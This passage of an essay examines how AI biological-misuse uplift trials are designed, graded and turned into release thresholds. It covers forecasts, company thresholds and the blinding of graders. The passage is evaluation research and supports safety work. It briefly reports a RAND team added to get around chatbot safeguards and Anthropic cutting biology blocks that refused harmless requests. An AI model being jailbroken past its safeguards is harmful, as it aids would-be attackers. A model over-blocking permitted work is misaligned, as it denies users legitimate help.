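2. **Sharing.** They put the plan, data and code where others can use them, and link to them in the paper.
3. **Verification.** An independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code produces the reported results and that the registration came before the data.
4. **Repeatability.** Independent teams rerun the same analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, and repeat the study with new participants.

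The fourth level has three parts because success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 percent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original paper, but only 34 percent came close to its numerical result. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

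Active Site's trial meets much of the second level, with a public registration, analysis plan and code. These let a reader redo the cell-culture test and see how much the result depends on the choice of method. OpenAI's 2024 report falls short of the first level for registration, under which researchers must state whether or not they registered the study.

The scale does not suit sealed studies well. Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, so a study must share its materials before it can count as verified. A study with dangerous tasks may instead need an inspector with clearance to confirm everything while the public sees only part of it. Under the guidelines, such a study would get little credit for the inspection, although this may be the strongest check available for the most sensitive research.

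## Agreeing beforehand what each result would mean

Pre-registration fixed which test would decide Active Site's trial, but it did not commit anyone to a conclusion about AI and biological weapons. In the trial, 4 of 77 novices finished the core tasks with AI and 5 of 76 finished without it. Skeptics and people worried about the risk can both accept those numbers and keep their original opinions, because either side can give several reasons why a laboratory result matters less than it seems to.

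One remedy is for people to state, before the results arrive, how each possible result would change their minds. Companies can similarly set a decision threshold in advance, which is a result that would trigger an action such as stronger safeguards.

### Four readings of a null result

The simplest explanation of Active Site's result is that a lack of hands-on skill is a barrier. Participants in the AI arm had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and leading models, yet more than nine in ten failed to finish the core tasks. If missing information had been the main obstacle, the AI arm should have done better than the other arm, because it had more help finding and understanding information.

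*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026), disputes this. It ranks laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, as does recognising common failures. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. The paper argues that people who cite tacit knowledge as a barrier group all these skills together, although the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones.

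The trial supports part of their argument. Most participants managed pipetting and cell culture, but most people in both arms failed at molecular cloning and virus production. The barrier may therefore be judgment about failed experiments more than manual skill. That would be less reassuring, because a better chatbot could supply some of that judgment. Jia and colleagues note that about 131,500 people earned degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, but most of them learned with teachers nearby, so the figure is weak evidence about a novice working alone. If novices with newer models finished at a much higher rate without extra bench training, that would count against the barrier interpretation.

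Other readers blame the models, citing the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the chat transcripts. If they are right, the same tasks should show uplift with 2026 models, so a second null result would count against their view. But there will always be a newer model, so someone could offer the same excuse after every trial. To rule that out, these readers would have to name a model and a success rate in advance, such as "at least 15 percent with the leading models of 2026".

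Another possible explanation is that the models were good enough but the novices used them badly. An attacker with months to practise might get much more from the same system than participants did after a four-hour course. Participants who sent more prompts were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This counts slightly against the explanation, but the number of prompts measures effort rather than skill. A better test would give some participants several weeks of practice with the models before the laboratory work. If they then did no better than those who took the short course, this explanation would fail.

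The remaining argument is that novices were the wrong people to test. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. People who already know what to ask can exploit a model's abilities sooner than novices can, so a trial of novices would reveal the danger late.

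The reply to this argument is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. The United States has more than 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. That gives about 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. For the two groups to pose equal risk, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice, which might be the case if a novice's chances are close to zero.

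A trial in which trained biologists gained nothing from AI would count against the focus on experts. Because experts differ widely in ability, researchers could compare each person with themselves by giving them one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half of them starting with AI. The focus on experts makes a trial of novices less important whatever its result, but it does not explain the null result. It is a fair position for people who held it before the trial, but suspicious if they adopted it afterwards.

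Three follow-up trials could separate these readings:

| Reading | Bench novices, 2026 models | Bench novices with long AI practice, mid-2025 models | Trained biologists, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is a barrier | Little or no uplift | Little or no uplift | Uplift possible |
| The models were too old | Uplift | Little or no uplift | Uplift |
| Novices used the models badly | Little uplift without more practice | Uplift | Uplift possible |
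| Experts are the group that matters | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Uplift |

Several interpretations could each be partly right, so useful commitments would state the size of each predicted effect as well as its direction. The trial with mid-2025 models may soon be impossible to run, because companies retire old systems.

### What forecasters said they would conclude

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected commitments of this kind before the results of Active Site's trial came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks.

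| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *0.8* |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Most respondents overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

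Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But virologists predicted more accurately than superforecasters how much AI would help, when that is measured as a ratio. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise a novice's chances by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double them. In percentage points, the two groups were almost level, with expected gains of 8 and 10 points.

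None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, so they somewhat overstate the evidence when they call the order of the groups robust. The order held in more than 75 percent of the samples when they resampled their data, so it may have changed in nearly a quarter of them. The virologists' forecast is still relevant to the dispute about hands-on skill. They know this work well, and they expected 30 percent of novices to finish without AI, but fewer than 7 percent did. For them, the trial should have been evidence that the work is harder to learn alone than they had thought.

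Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Other news during the three months between surveys may also have changed some estimates.

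The forecasters also estimated outbreak risk for several possible results of a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI arm and 5 percent of the internet arm finished, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would reach 1.3 percent.

These answers record what people would concede. A respondent who answered 0.7 percent can't later dismiss a fivefold uplift as a laboratory curiosity without explaining what changed. The answers also commit people in the other direction, because a consistent estimate has to be an average of the estimates that would follow each result. For a trial with two possible results, where *p* is the probability of finding uplift:

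*estimate now = p × estimate after uplift + (1 − p) × estimate after no uplift*

Suppose someone's estimate is 0.3 percent, and they think there is a 10 percent chance that a study will find a fivefold uplift, which would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent. If the study finds no uplift, their estimate must then fall to about 0.26 percent. Anyone who would become more worried after a bad result must be willing to become a little less worried after a good one. The 30 people who left their estimates unchanged were not necessarily inconsistent, since a person who had expected roughly the actual result had little reason to change their estimate.

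With a fivefold uplift, estimated risk slightly more than doubles, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. This may understate the effect on misuse, because the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots hardly affect. If accidents made up 0.2 of the original 0.3 percent, the remaining risk would have risen from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, which is also fivefold. The survey would have been more useful for judging misuse if it had separated accidents from attacks.

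The forecasts have other weaknesses as commitments. There were 17 virologists, so a few different answers could move the median a long way. Readers also can't tell from the published medians whether each person later revised their estimate as far as they had said they would. The second set of forecasts covered a much narrower range than the first, but respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

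Few respondents expected to have to honour the larger concessions. After they learned the 2025 result, their median forecast for success with AI was 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Most of them apparently did not think that old models fully explained the 2025 result. If Active Site's new trial finds a 25 percent success rate with AI, it will contradict most of these forecasts, and the respondents have already recorded how much more worried they would be.

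### How companies turn trials into release decisions

In 2025, Anthropic came close to basing its decision about how to release Claude Opus 4 on a numerical test result. According to the Future of Life Institute, contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

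The measured gain was about half of the fivefold threshold, but Anthropic still released the model under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. The threshold therefore did not determine the decision, and a company with that discretion could also withhold safeguards when a result exceeds the threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the part of the system card that covers them, gives some of the scores. In the virology trial, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences.

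In the scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. But the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above a benchmark of 0.80, so the automated tests looked more worrying than the trials with people. Readers can judge the company's interpretation only if they know which kind of evidence it had planned to trust when the two disagreed.

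The human exercises in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 had no comparison group working without AI. In one, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it 0. The median of the chemistry ratings is 3 and the mean is 2, so a rule such as "act if the average is above 2.5" would need to specify which average.

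Another exercise tested whether generalists with AI could match specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

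This finding bears directly on CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, mainly because its strategic judgment is weak and it tends to make mistakes that only experts catch. That may well be right, since defending a crop is a different job from developing a weapon, and five teams is a very small sample. But the definition of CB-2 contains no number, so an outsider can't tell what result in this exercise would have counted towards crossing it.

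By November the exercises were larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what the teams had done in 16 hours, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, the estimated speed-up rose from about 4 times to 7.5 times. Feasibility stayed low, however, with no report scoring above 3 out of 10. The decision therefore depended on whether Anthropic considered speed-up or feasibility more important.

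Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have meant that it had. He described the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, which he said usually leads to good decisions. He worried that a series of modest improvements could take a model past the danger point without any one assessment detecting it.

Anthropic also gives less weight to uplift trials once safeguards are in place. Its policy allows it to skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, and to spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections already exist. The company treats recent models as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, without being certain that they have. This saves money and errs towards caution, but it also makes another trial of novices unlikely to change how the company releases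 a model, whatever the result.

OpenAI's biological threshold also describes a capability in words. BGR, a technology news site, reported that a model reaches the "High" level if it could help novices with basic relevant training enough to enable them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI placed its o3 model below that level. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach it and was increasing its safety testing. A public forecast like this is useful because people are more likely to notice if the company later moves the threshold.

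### When the line moves

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 during 2026, as its models approached that threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a companion page to the online summary of the April system card, describes CB-2 as the ability to help even well-resourced expert teams create novel weapons with catastrophic potential beyond anything in history. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

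In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. By September, the definition of CB-2 required a model to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

Replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than giving significant help to a well-resourced team, which sounds close to the April description. A critic could conclude that Anthropic raised the threshold just as a model reached it. But the new wording may have clarified an existing standard, because according to the April summary, a CB-2 model would already have had to work at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team. Anthropic also restricted access to sensitive biology research in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had crossed the threshold, so the change did not obviously weaken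 protection.

Companies have good reason to revise their early thresholds, which rest on little evidence. They could make revisions easier to trust by announcing them before testing the next model and then assessing that model under both the old and the new wording. Outsiders could then see whether the revision changed the decision.

The action that follows a threshold can change too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to stop blocking harmless requests, while still barring sensitive work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The earlier filter may well have been too strict, but a promise of "strong safeguards" above a threshold leaves a lot of room for change unless the company defines how strong they must be.

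Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it widely with stronger protections. In biology, Anthropic kept its split between a public and a restricted version for its November models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For both companies, a threshold mainly determines who gets access and with what protections.

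### Proposals for fixing thresholds

Existing proposals cover different steps between running a test and acting on its result. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers only disclosure. It sets out what companies should report about their tests and leaves them to decide how to act on the results. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM's finding that no company's report met the standard's criteria. Fuller disclosure would have included the range of possible scores on Anthropic's test, which would have answered Ho and Berg's question about whether anyone could have reached the fivefold threshold. Even with full disclosure, outsiders often cannot repeat a test that used a private version of a model.

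Amazon's threshold exceedance framework of July 2026 goes further by setting criteria that the results must all meet before researchers declare uplift. The central criterion, *material uplift*, requires at least one measure of plan quality to pass Amazon's tests of significance and size for both new and revised plans. The others cover whether the model gives expert-level instruction, whether it gives technical instructions at all, and whether the plans look likely enough to succeed compared with past attacks.

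Two of these criteria did little to separate dangerous results from harmless ones. The framework requires experts to rate at least 10 percent of the conversations they sample as expert-level, and the shares ranged from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. It also requires technical instruction in more than 70 percent of AI-assisted plans, and the share was at least 96 percent in every domain. A criterion that every capable model passes has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that expert-level instruction is now a baseline ability.

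Requiring uplift for both new and existing plans makes real uplift easier to miss. If, for one measure, each comparison has an independent 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 36 percent of the time. The framework partly compensates by using many measures, but someone who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms might prefer to act when either comparison shows uplift.

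The one-tenth rule also has close calls. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts with GPT-4 gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10. A tenth of that scale's range is 0.9 points, so the gain would have missed the threshold by 0.02 points, even under the analysis in which it was statistically significant. Any fixed threshold will produce near misses, but Amazon's has the advantage that the company set it beforehand and then acted on the result for radiological weapons.

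RAND's "if-then" report, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), focuses on what to do about hazardous capabilities. It finds that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and it links particular hazardous capabilities to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take to prepare. The report covers AI tools for biological work rather than general chatbots, so a trial of novices would often be the wrong way to test whether its triggers had been met. Its approach could still apply to chatbots, and would fill a gap in a reporting standard such as STREAM, which does not specify what should happen after a bad result.

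Some people who work on biosecurity support the idea. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured frameworks that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses, and wanted measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, likewise called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

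Thresholds also differ between companies. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) call the existing ones ad hoc and propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit. Their example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm it would add, so the same model could cross one and not the other. They worry that companies with strict thresholds will come under pressure to match competitors with weak ones.

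### Why one number can mislead

Uplift and risk are different quantities, which makes any common number hard to choose. A laboratory trial covers only a few links of the chain from intention to attack that Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study. Anterola and colleagues express the wider calculation as a formula:

*expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

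An uplift trial provides evidence about how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack and AI doubles each person's chance of success. If that chance was one in a million without AI, AI adds one expected success every 100,000 years. If it was one in a thousand, AI adds one every 100 years. The uplift ratio is 2 in both cases, but the added risk is a thousand times greater in the second. AI might also change the number of attempts, for instance by making an attack seem feasible, and a trial with paid volunteers can't measure that.

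An uplift score that is acceptable for a model restricted to vetted users might not be acceptable for one that anyone can download. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by a factor for access, which is lower in the first case and can be higher in the second. When they tried to turn their formula into a numerical minimum for biology, they found that the evidence was insufficient to support one.

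A threshold given as a single number also leaves open how to treat uncertainty. In Active Site's trial, the risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two companies could both have set their threshold at "a doubling of success" and still responded differently to this result. One that promised to act if the best estimate reached 2 would have done nothing, while one that promised to act unless the data ruled out a doubling would have strengthened its safeguards.

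None of this justifies leaving the decision until after the results. A threshold can allow for uncertainty if it is applied to the top of the interval, and for access if it is set separately for open and guarded models. Thresholds will also need updating, as Gupta and colleagues expect for their own framework when ordinary tools improve.

It is harder to establish how uplift changes risk, but conditional forecasts could provide a rough estimate. Before each trial, a company could ask an outside panel to estimate the risk for each range of results, and set its threshold where that estimate exceeded a level the company had already declared unacceptable. The 200-fold range in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that the panel would disagree widely, so the company would also have to decide in advance whose estimates to use and how to combine them.

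## Blinding participants, staff and graders

Fixing a decision threshold in advance does not help if the scores compared with it are biased. Graders who know which plans came from the AI arm, and who expect AI to help, may give those plans an extra point without noticing. The model could then cross the threshold because of what the graders believed. Blinding the graders to which arm each plan came from prevents this.

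Researchers can try to blind four groups of people, each of whom could distort a trial in a different way:

| Who | What they might do if they knew the arm | Can an uplift trial blind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Work harder, give up, drop out or look for AI elsewhere | Almost never |
| Supervising staff | Give one arm more help or encouragement | Partly |
| Graders | Score the same work higher or lower | Yes for laboratory samples, with difficulty for written plans |
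| Analysts | Choose the test or the exclusions that suit their view | Yes |

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) uses the medical names for these problems. Participants and staff introduce *performance bias* when the two arms are treated differently in ways other than the thing under test. Graders introduce *ascertainment bias* when they measure the two arms differently. Recruiting more people reduces neither, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) warns that no statistical technique can reliably correct for such bias afterwards.

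### How large grader bias is in medicine

The most convincing evidence for blinding assessors comes from medical trials in which two assessors judged the same patients, only one of whom knew who had received the treatment. In 2012 the medical researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled such trials with yes-or-no outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports the result as a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A ratio of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference, so 0.64 means that the assessors who knew made treatments look considerably better than the blinded assessors did.

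A bias of that size could make a useless AI look helpful in an uplift study. If a blinded grader would pass 20 plans out of 100 in each arm, the odds of passing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing by 0.64 to account for the bias raises the odds in the AI arm to 0.39, or about 28 plans in 100. The study would then report 28 successes with AI and 20 without, a difference due entirely to the grader.

Later estimates are mostly smaller. Pitre and colleagues combined three studies of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). In the same example, that would turn 20 passes into 22 or 23. They got 0.82 when they combined studies that compared blinded trials with separate unblinded ones. But the one such study that adjusted for other differences between the trials found no exaggeration, with a ratio of 1.04 and a wide margin of error.

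The bias depends on how subjective the outcome is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 when subjective outcomes were pooled with objective ones such as deaths. Even subjective outcomes do not always show a bias. For drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors overall and 1.01 for subjective harms. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to an unblinded result.

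Medical researchers often don't blind outcome assessors in open trials (*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, 2015), although earlier reviews had found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 27 to 68 percent, depending on the type of outcome.

Medical trials are a weaker guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. Assessors in those trials usually hope that the treatment works, and *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* notes that unblinded assessors tended to over-rate treated patients. Graders of AI-assisted plans may be biased in either direction. A grader who has warned about AI for years might see danger in an ordinary plan, while one who thinks the alarm is overblown might look harder for its flaws.

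### How Active Site hid the arms

Active Site's laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had strong protection against grader bias. An independent statistician assigned participants using public random numbers and uploaded the list directly to the trial's database, which hid the assignments. The staff had no access to the list.

Each participant then went by a pseudonym in the laboratory, such as "Wise Wolf", while their samples carried a separate code that they had to keep secret. The two arms worked in separate rooms, so staff could tell which arm Wise Wolf was in, but not which samples were Wise Wolf's.

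Two coordinators, called "sample couriers", collected the samples. They knew which arm each sample came from, but they took no part in designing the trial, assessing the samples or analysing the data. The assessors received samples from both arms mixed together in batches, so they could not infer a sample's arm from its delivery time.

Instruments did most of the grading. For example, a machine counted living cells and an outside company read the DNA. But people still decide whether to repeat an odd reading, and in two of the tasks staff checked results that participants had worked out themselves. Blinding protected those decisions from people's expectations. A committee of three, who also didn't know which arm each participant was in, decided who had attended enough sessions to count as a regular participant.

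To test such a procedure, assessors can simply be asked at the end to guess which arm each sample came from. If they do no better than chance, the blinding worked. Active Site's paper does not report this test, but the samples were coded and in mixed batches, so assessors had little information to base a guess on.

### Why participants always know

Researchers have no placebo for a chatbot, because a participant who received useless answers would notice within minutes. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about uplift studies, explain that people use an AI system openly and in conversation, and that it is central to how they do the task. Researchers could give everyone a working chatbot and hide which model it was. That would even out expectations, but, like Reflection AI's study, it could not show the total effect of having AI.

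Participants' expectations may therefore affect the result. Paskov and colleagues say that researchers have to choose whether to treat this as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. For misuse, the answer differs between the arms. A real attacker with a chatbot also knows they have it and may persist because of it, so extra confidence in the AI arm is realistic. But a real attacker without a chatbot has not just been assigned to go without one, so if people in the internet arm give up out of disappointment, the trial itself has caused their failure.

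*Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that control groups in medicine tend to lose more people than treatment groups when participants know their arm. In Active Site's trial, 64 of the 76 people in the internet arm and 64 of the 77 in the AI arm attended regularly and stayed to the end, so there was no sign that people without AI were more likely to leave.

The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about workload. In the first week both arms rated their effort at 5.7 and their frustration at 5.1. By the eighth week effort had fallen to 5.4 in the internet arm and 5.1 in the AI arm, and frustration had fallen to 4.5 and 4.1. The gaps between the arms are small compared with the differences between individuals, and the internet arm reported slightly more effort than the AI arm.

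The groups did differ on one questionnaire item in the first week, when people with AI rated their own performance at 5.8 and people without it at 5.0, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Higher numbers mean worse performance on the usual form of this questionnaire, but the paper does not state whether Active Site kept that direction. The gap could therefore reflect early confidence or early disappointment.

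Confidence in AI fell in the AI arm and rose in the internet arm over the trial, while effort changed less. A placebo effect is unlikely to explain any lead the AI arm held late in the trial, because its members were losing confidence in the tool. The internet arm's growing sense of missing out is more worrying, since it could have discouraged people and made AI look more helpful than it was. Discouragement can't explain the main result, because the trial found no significant uplift on its primary outcome, but it may account for a little of the AI arm's lead in cell culture.

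The risk is probably greater when the same people alternate between working with AI and without it, as ten of the novices did in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. They repeatedly lost access to the AI and may well have put less effort into the tasks without it.

The surveys also suggest that participants' opinions are a poor substitute for measured results. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that people in medical trials who knew which group they were in exaggerated self-reported outcomes by 0.56 standard deviations, slightly more than a medium effect. Anthropic's expert ratings of September 2026 have this weakness, because the experts knew they were using the model and rated their own experience of it.

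### The RAND study of written plans

Blinding is hardest when the outcome is a document, because a person has to read and judge it. In an early example, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers planned a fictional attack over seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Besides these 12 main teams, three more had different mixes of experience.

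Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans on a scale from 1, for a plan that could not work at all, to 9, for one without flaws. The biologists judged whether the biology was feasible, and the security experts judged the rest of the operation. RAND multiplied the two groups' average ratings and took the square root, so a lopsided plan scores lower than a balanced one with the same ordinary average. A plan rated 3 on both counts scores 3, while a plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2.

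The experts first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained why, and then the expert who had given the highest did the same. The others added their comments, and everyone submitted a final score.

The internet-only teams did better on average than the teams with chatbots (3.52 against 3.30), but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). Teams with one chatbot did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did somewhat worse. None of the plans was satisfactory.

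Mouton and colleagues do not state whether the experts who graded the teams' work knew which teams had a chatbot. In OpenAI's study, published the same month, the graders did not know which arm each participant was in. Even if RAND removed the labels identifying the teams with a chatbot, the experts may have recognised some of the work, because two of the eight were RAND researchers, two came from the contractor Gryphon Scientific, and those two organisations supplied all 45 team members.

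One plan was especially easy to identify. After the other teams ran into refusals, RAND added a team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards. This team finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion used for the other plans. It received the highest score, 5.24. The other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after discussion. A similar drop would have put the late team below the best of the main teams, which scored 5.11. The late team also succeeded mostly through careful reading of published research, not through the chatbot, so its score is weak evidence about uplift.

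That half-point drop is more than twice the difference between the arms, so the way the experts reached their scores affected the numbers more than access to a chatbot did. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it also lets one expert's guess about where a plan came from influence the other seven. Mouton and colleagues suggest that future graders could mostly work separately and discuss only large disagreements, which would save time and limit this problem.

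### When the writing gives the arm away

Removing the names from a plan does not hide that a chatbot wrote part of it. Chatbots tend to produce smooth, evenly organised text with headings, lists and warnings, and participants often paste it in unchanged. People using only the internet are more likely to leave uneven notes and copied links. Length is another clue if, as OpenAI suspected, people with a chatbot write more down.

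A grader doesn't need to be certain to introduce a bias. Suppose a grader guesses the arm correctly with probability *g*, and adds *b* points to every plan that seems to come from the AI arm. Plans from the AI arm gain *b* points with probability *g*, and plans from the internet arm gain them with probability 1 − *g*. The false difference between the arms is then:

*bias = b × (2g − 1)*

If the grader is only guessing, *g* is 0.5 and the bias is zero. If the grader is right 80 percent of the time and adds half a point, the bias is 0.3 points, which is more than the difference RAND found. A grader who distrusts chatbots would subtract points, making the bias negative.

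Polished writing can also raise a score when the grader never thinks about AI, because a clear document looks more competent. This is a mistake when grading an attack plan, which is for the attacker's own use and is no more likely to work if it is well written.

The first remedy is to have an editor or an AI system *rewrite every plan in one style*. This addresses both problems, but it can also change the substance. An AI system that tidies a confused paragraph may also correct an error in it, and because weak plans contain more errors, rewriting could shrink a real difference between the arms. Researchers could check for this by having graders score some plans in both versions. In a study of weapons planning, rewriting also means that one more person or system handles each dangerous document. It is often simpler to prevent the problem by asking participants to answer in short fields on a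 form, where style hardly shows. But a form reveals which questions a plan has to answer, and working that out may be part of what AI helps with.

A *fixed rubric*, like the one Deloitte used for Anthropic, lists what a good plan must contain and how many points each item earns, which leaves graders less room to rely on a general impression. But a long answer will match more items by luck, which favours chatbot users unless wrong statements lose points. The researchers also need to write the rubric before they see any model's answers, or they may end up giving points for whatever the model happens to mention. Rubrics also need narrow scenarios. Walsh observed that one or two people could feasibly grade 100 responses for OpenAI because it used a single scenario, whereas RAND needed many experts to judge 15 very different plans. However, OpenAI's single scenario may not represent others.

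Researchers can also use *several graders* and report how well they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when nearly every plan fails. Suppose two graders each call 10 of 100 plans workable, but only three plans are on both lists. They agree on those three and on 83 failures, which is 86 percent agreement. Two graders who each picked 10 plans at random would agree 82 percent of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

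*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mouton and colleagues write that their experts initially agreed on most cases, but they give no statistic. Nearly every plan scored low, so some of that agreement would be expected by chance.

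Good agreement shows that graders are consistent, but they may share a bias, such as marking down prose they recognise as a chatbot's. Researchers who report agreement statistics therefore also need to ask graders to guess each plan's arm after scoring it, a test that would have suited Active Site too. They can then check whether graders who guessed well also favoured one arm.

*AI graders* are fast and cheap, and they apply the same instructions to every plan. But an AI system may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which is the bias that blinding is meant to remove. It may also miss a practical flaw an experienced biologist would see, or refuse to read the plan. Researchers could sensibly have a model from a different developer grade every plan, have blinded experts grade a random sample, and rely on the model's scores only if they match the experts' equally well in both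 arms.

None of these remedies is enough alone. For most studies, a short answer form, a rubric written in advance and a test of whether graders can guess the study arm would probably help more than rewriting, and take less work.

### Recoding the data after the result

Grading can continue after a trial ends. Researchers may go back to the records and classify what happened in a new way, when everyone already knows the result. SecureBio and RAND did this with Active Site's trial in November 2026.

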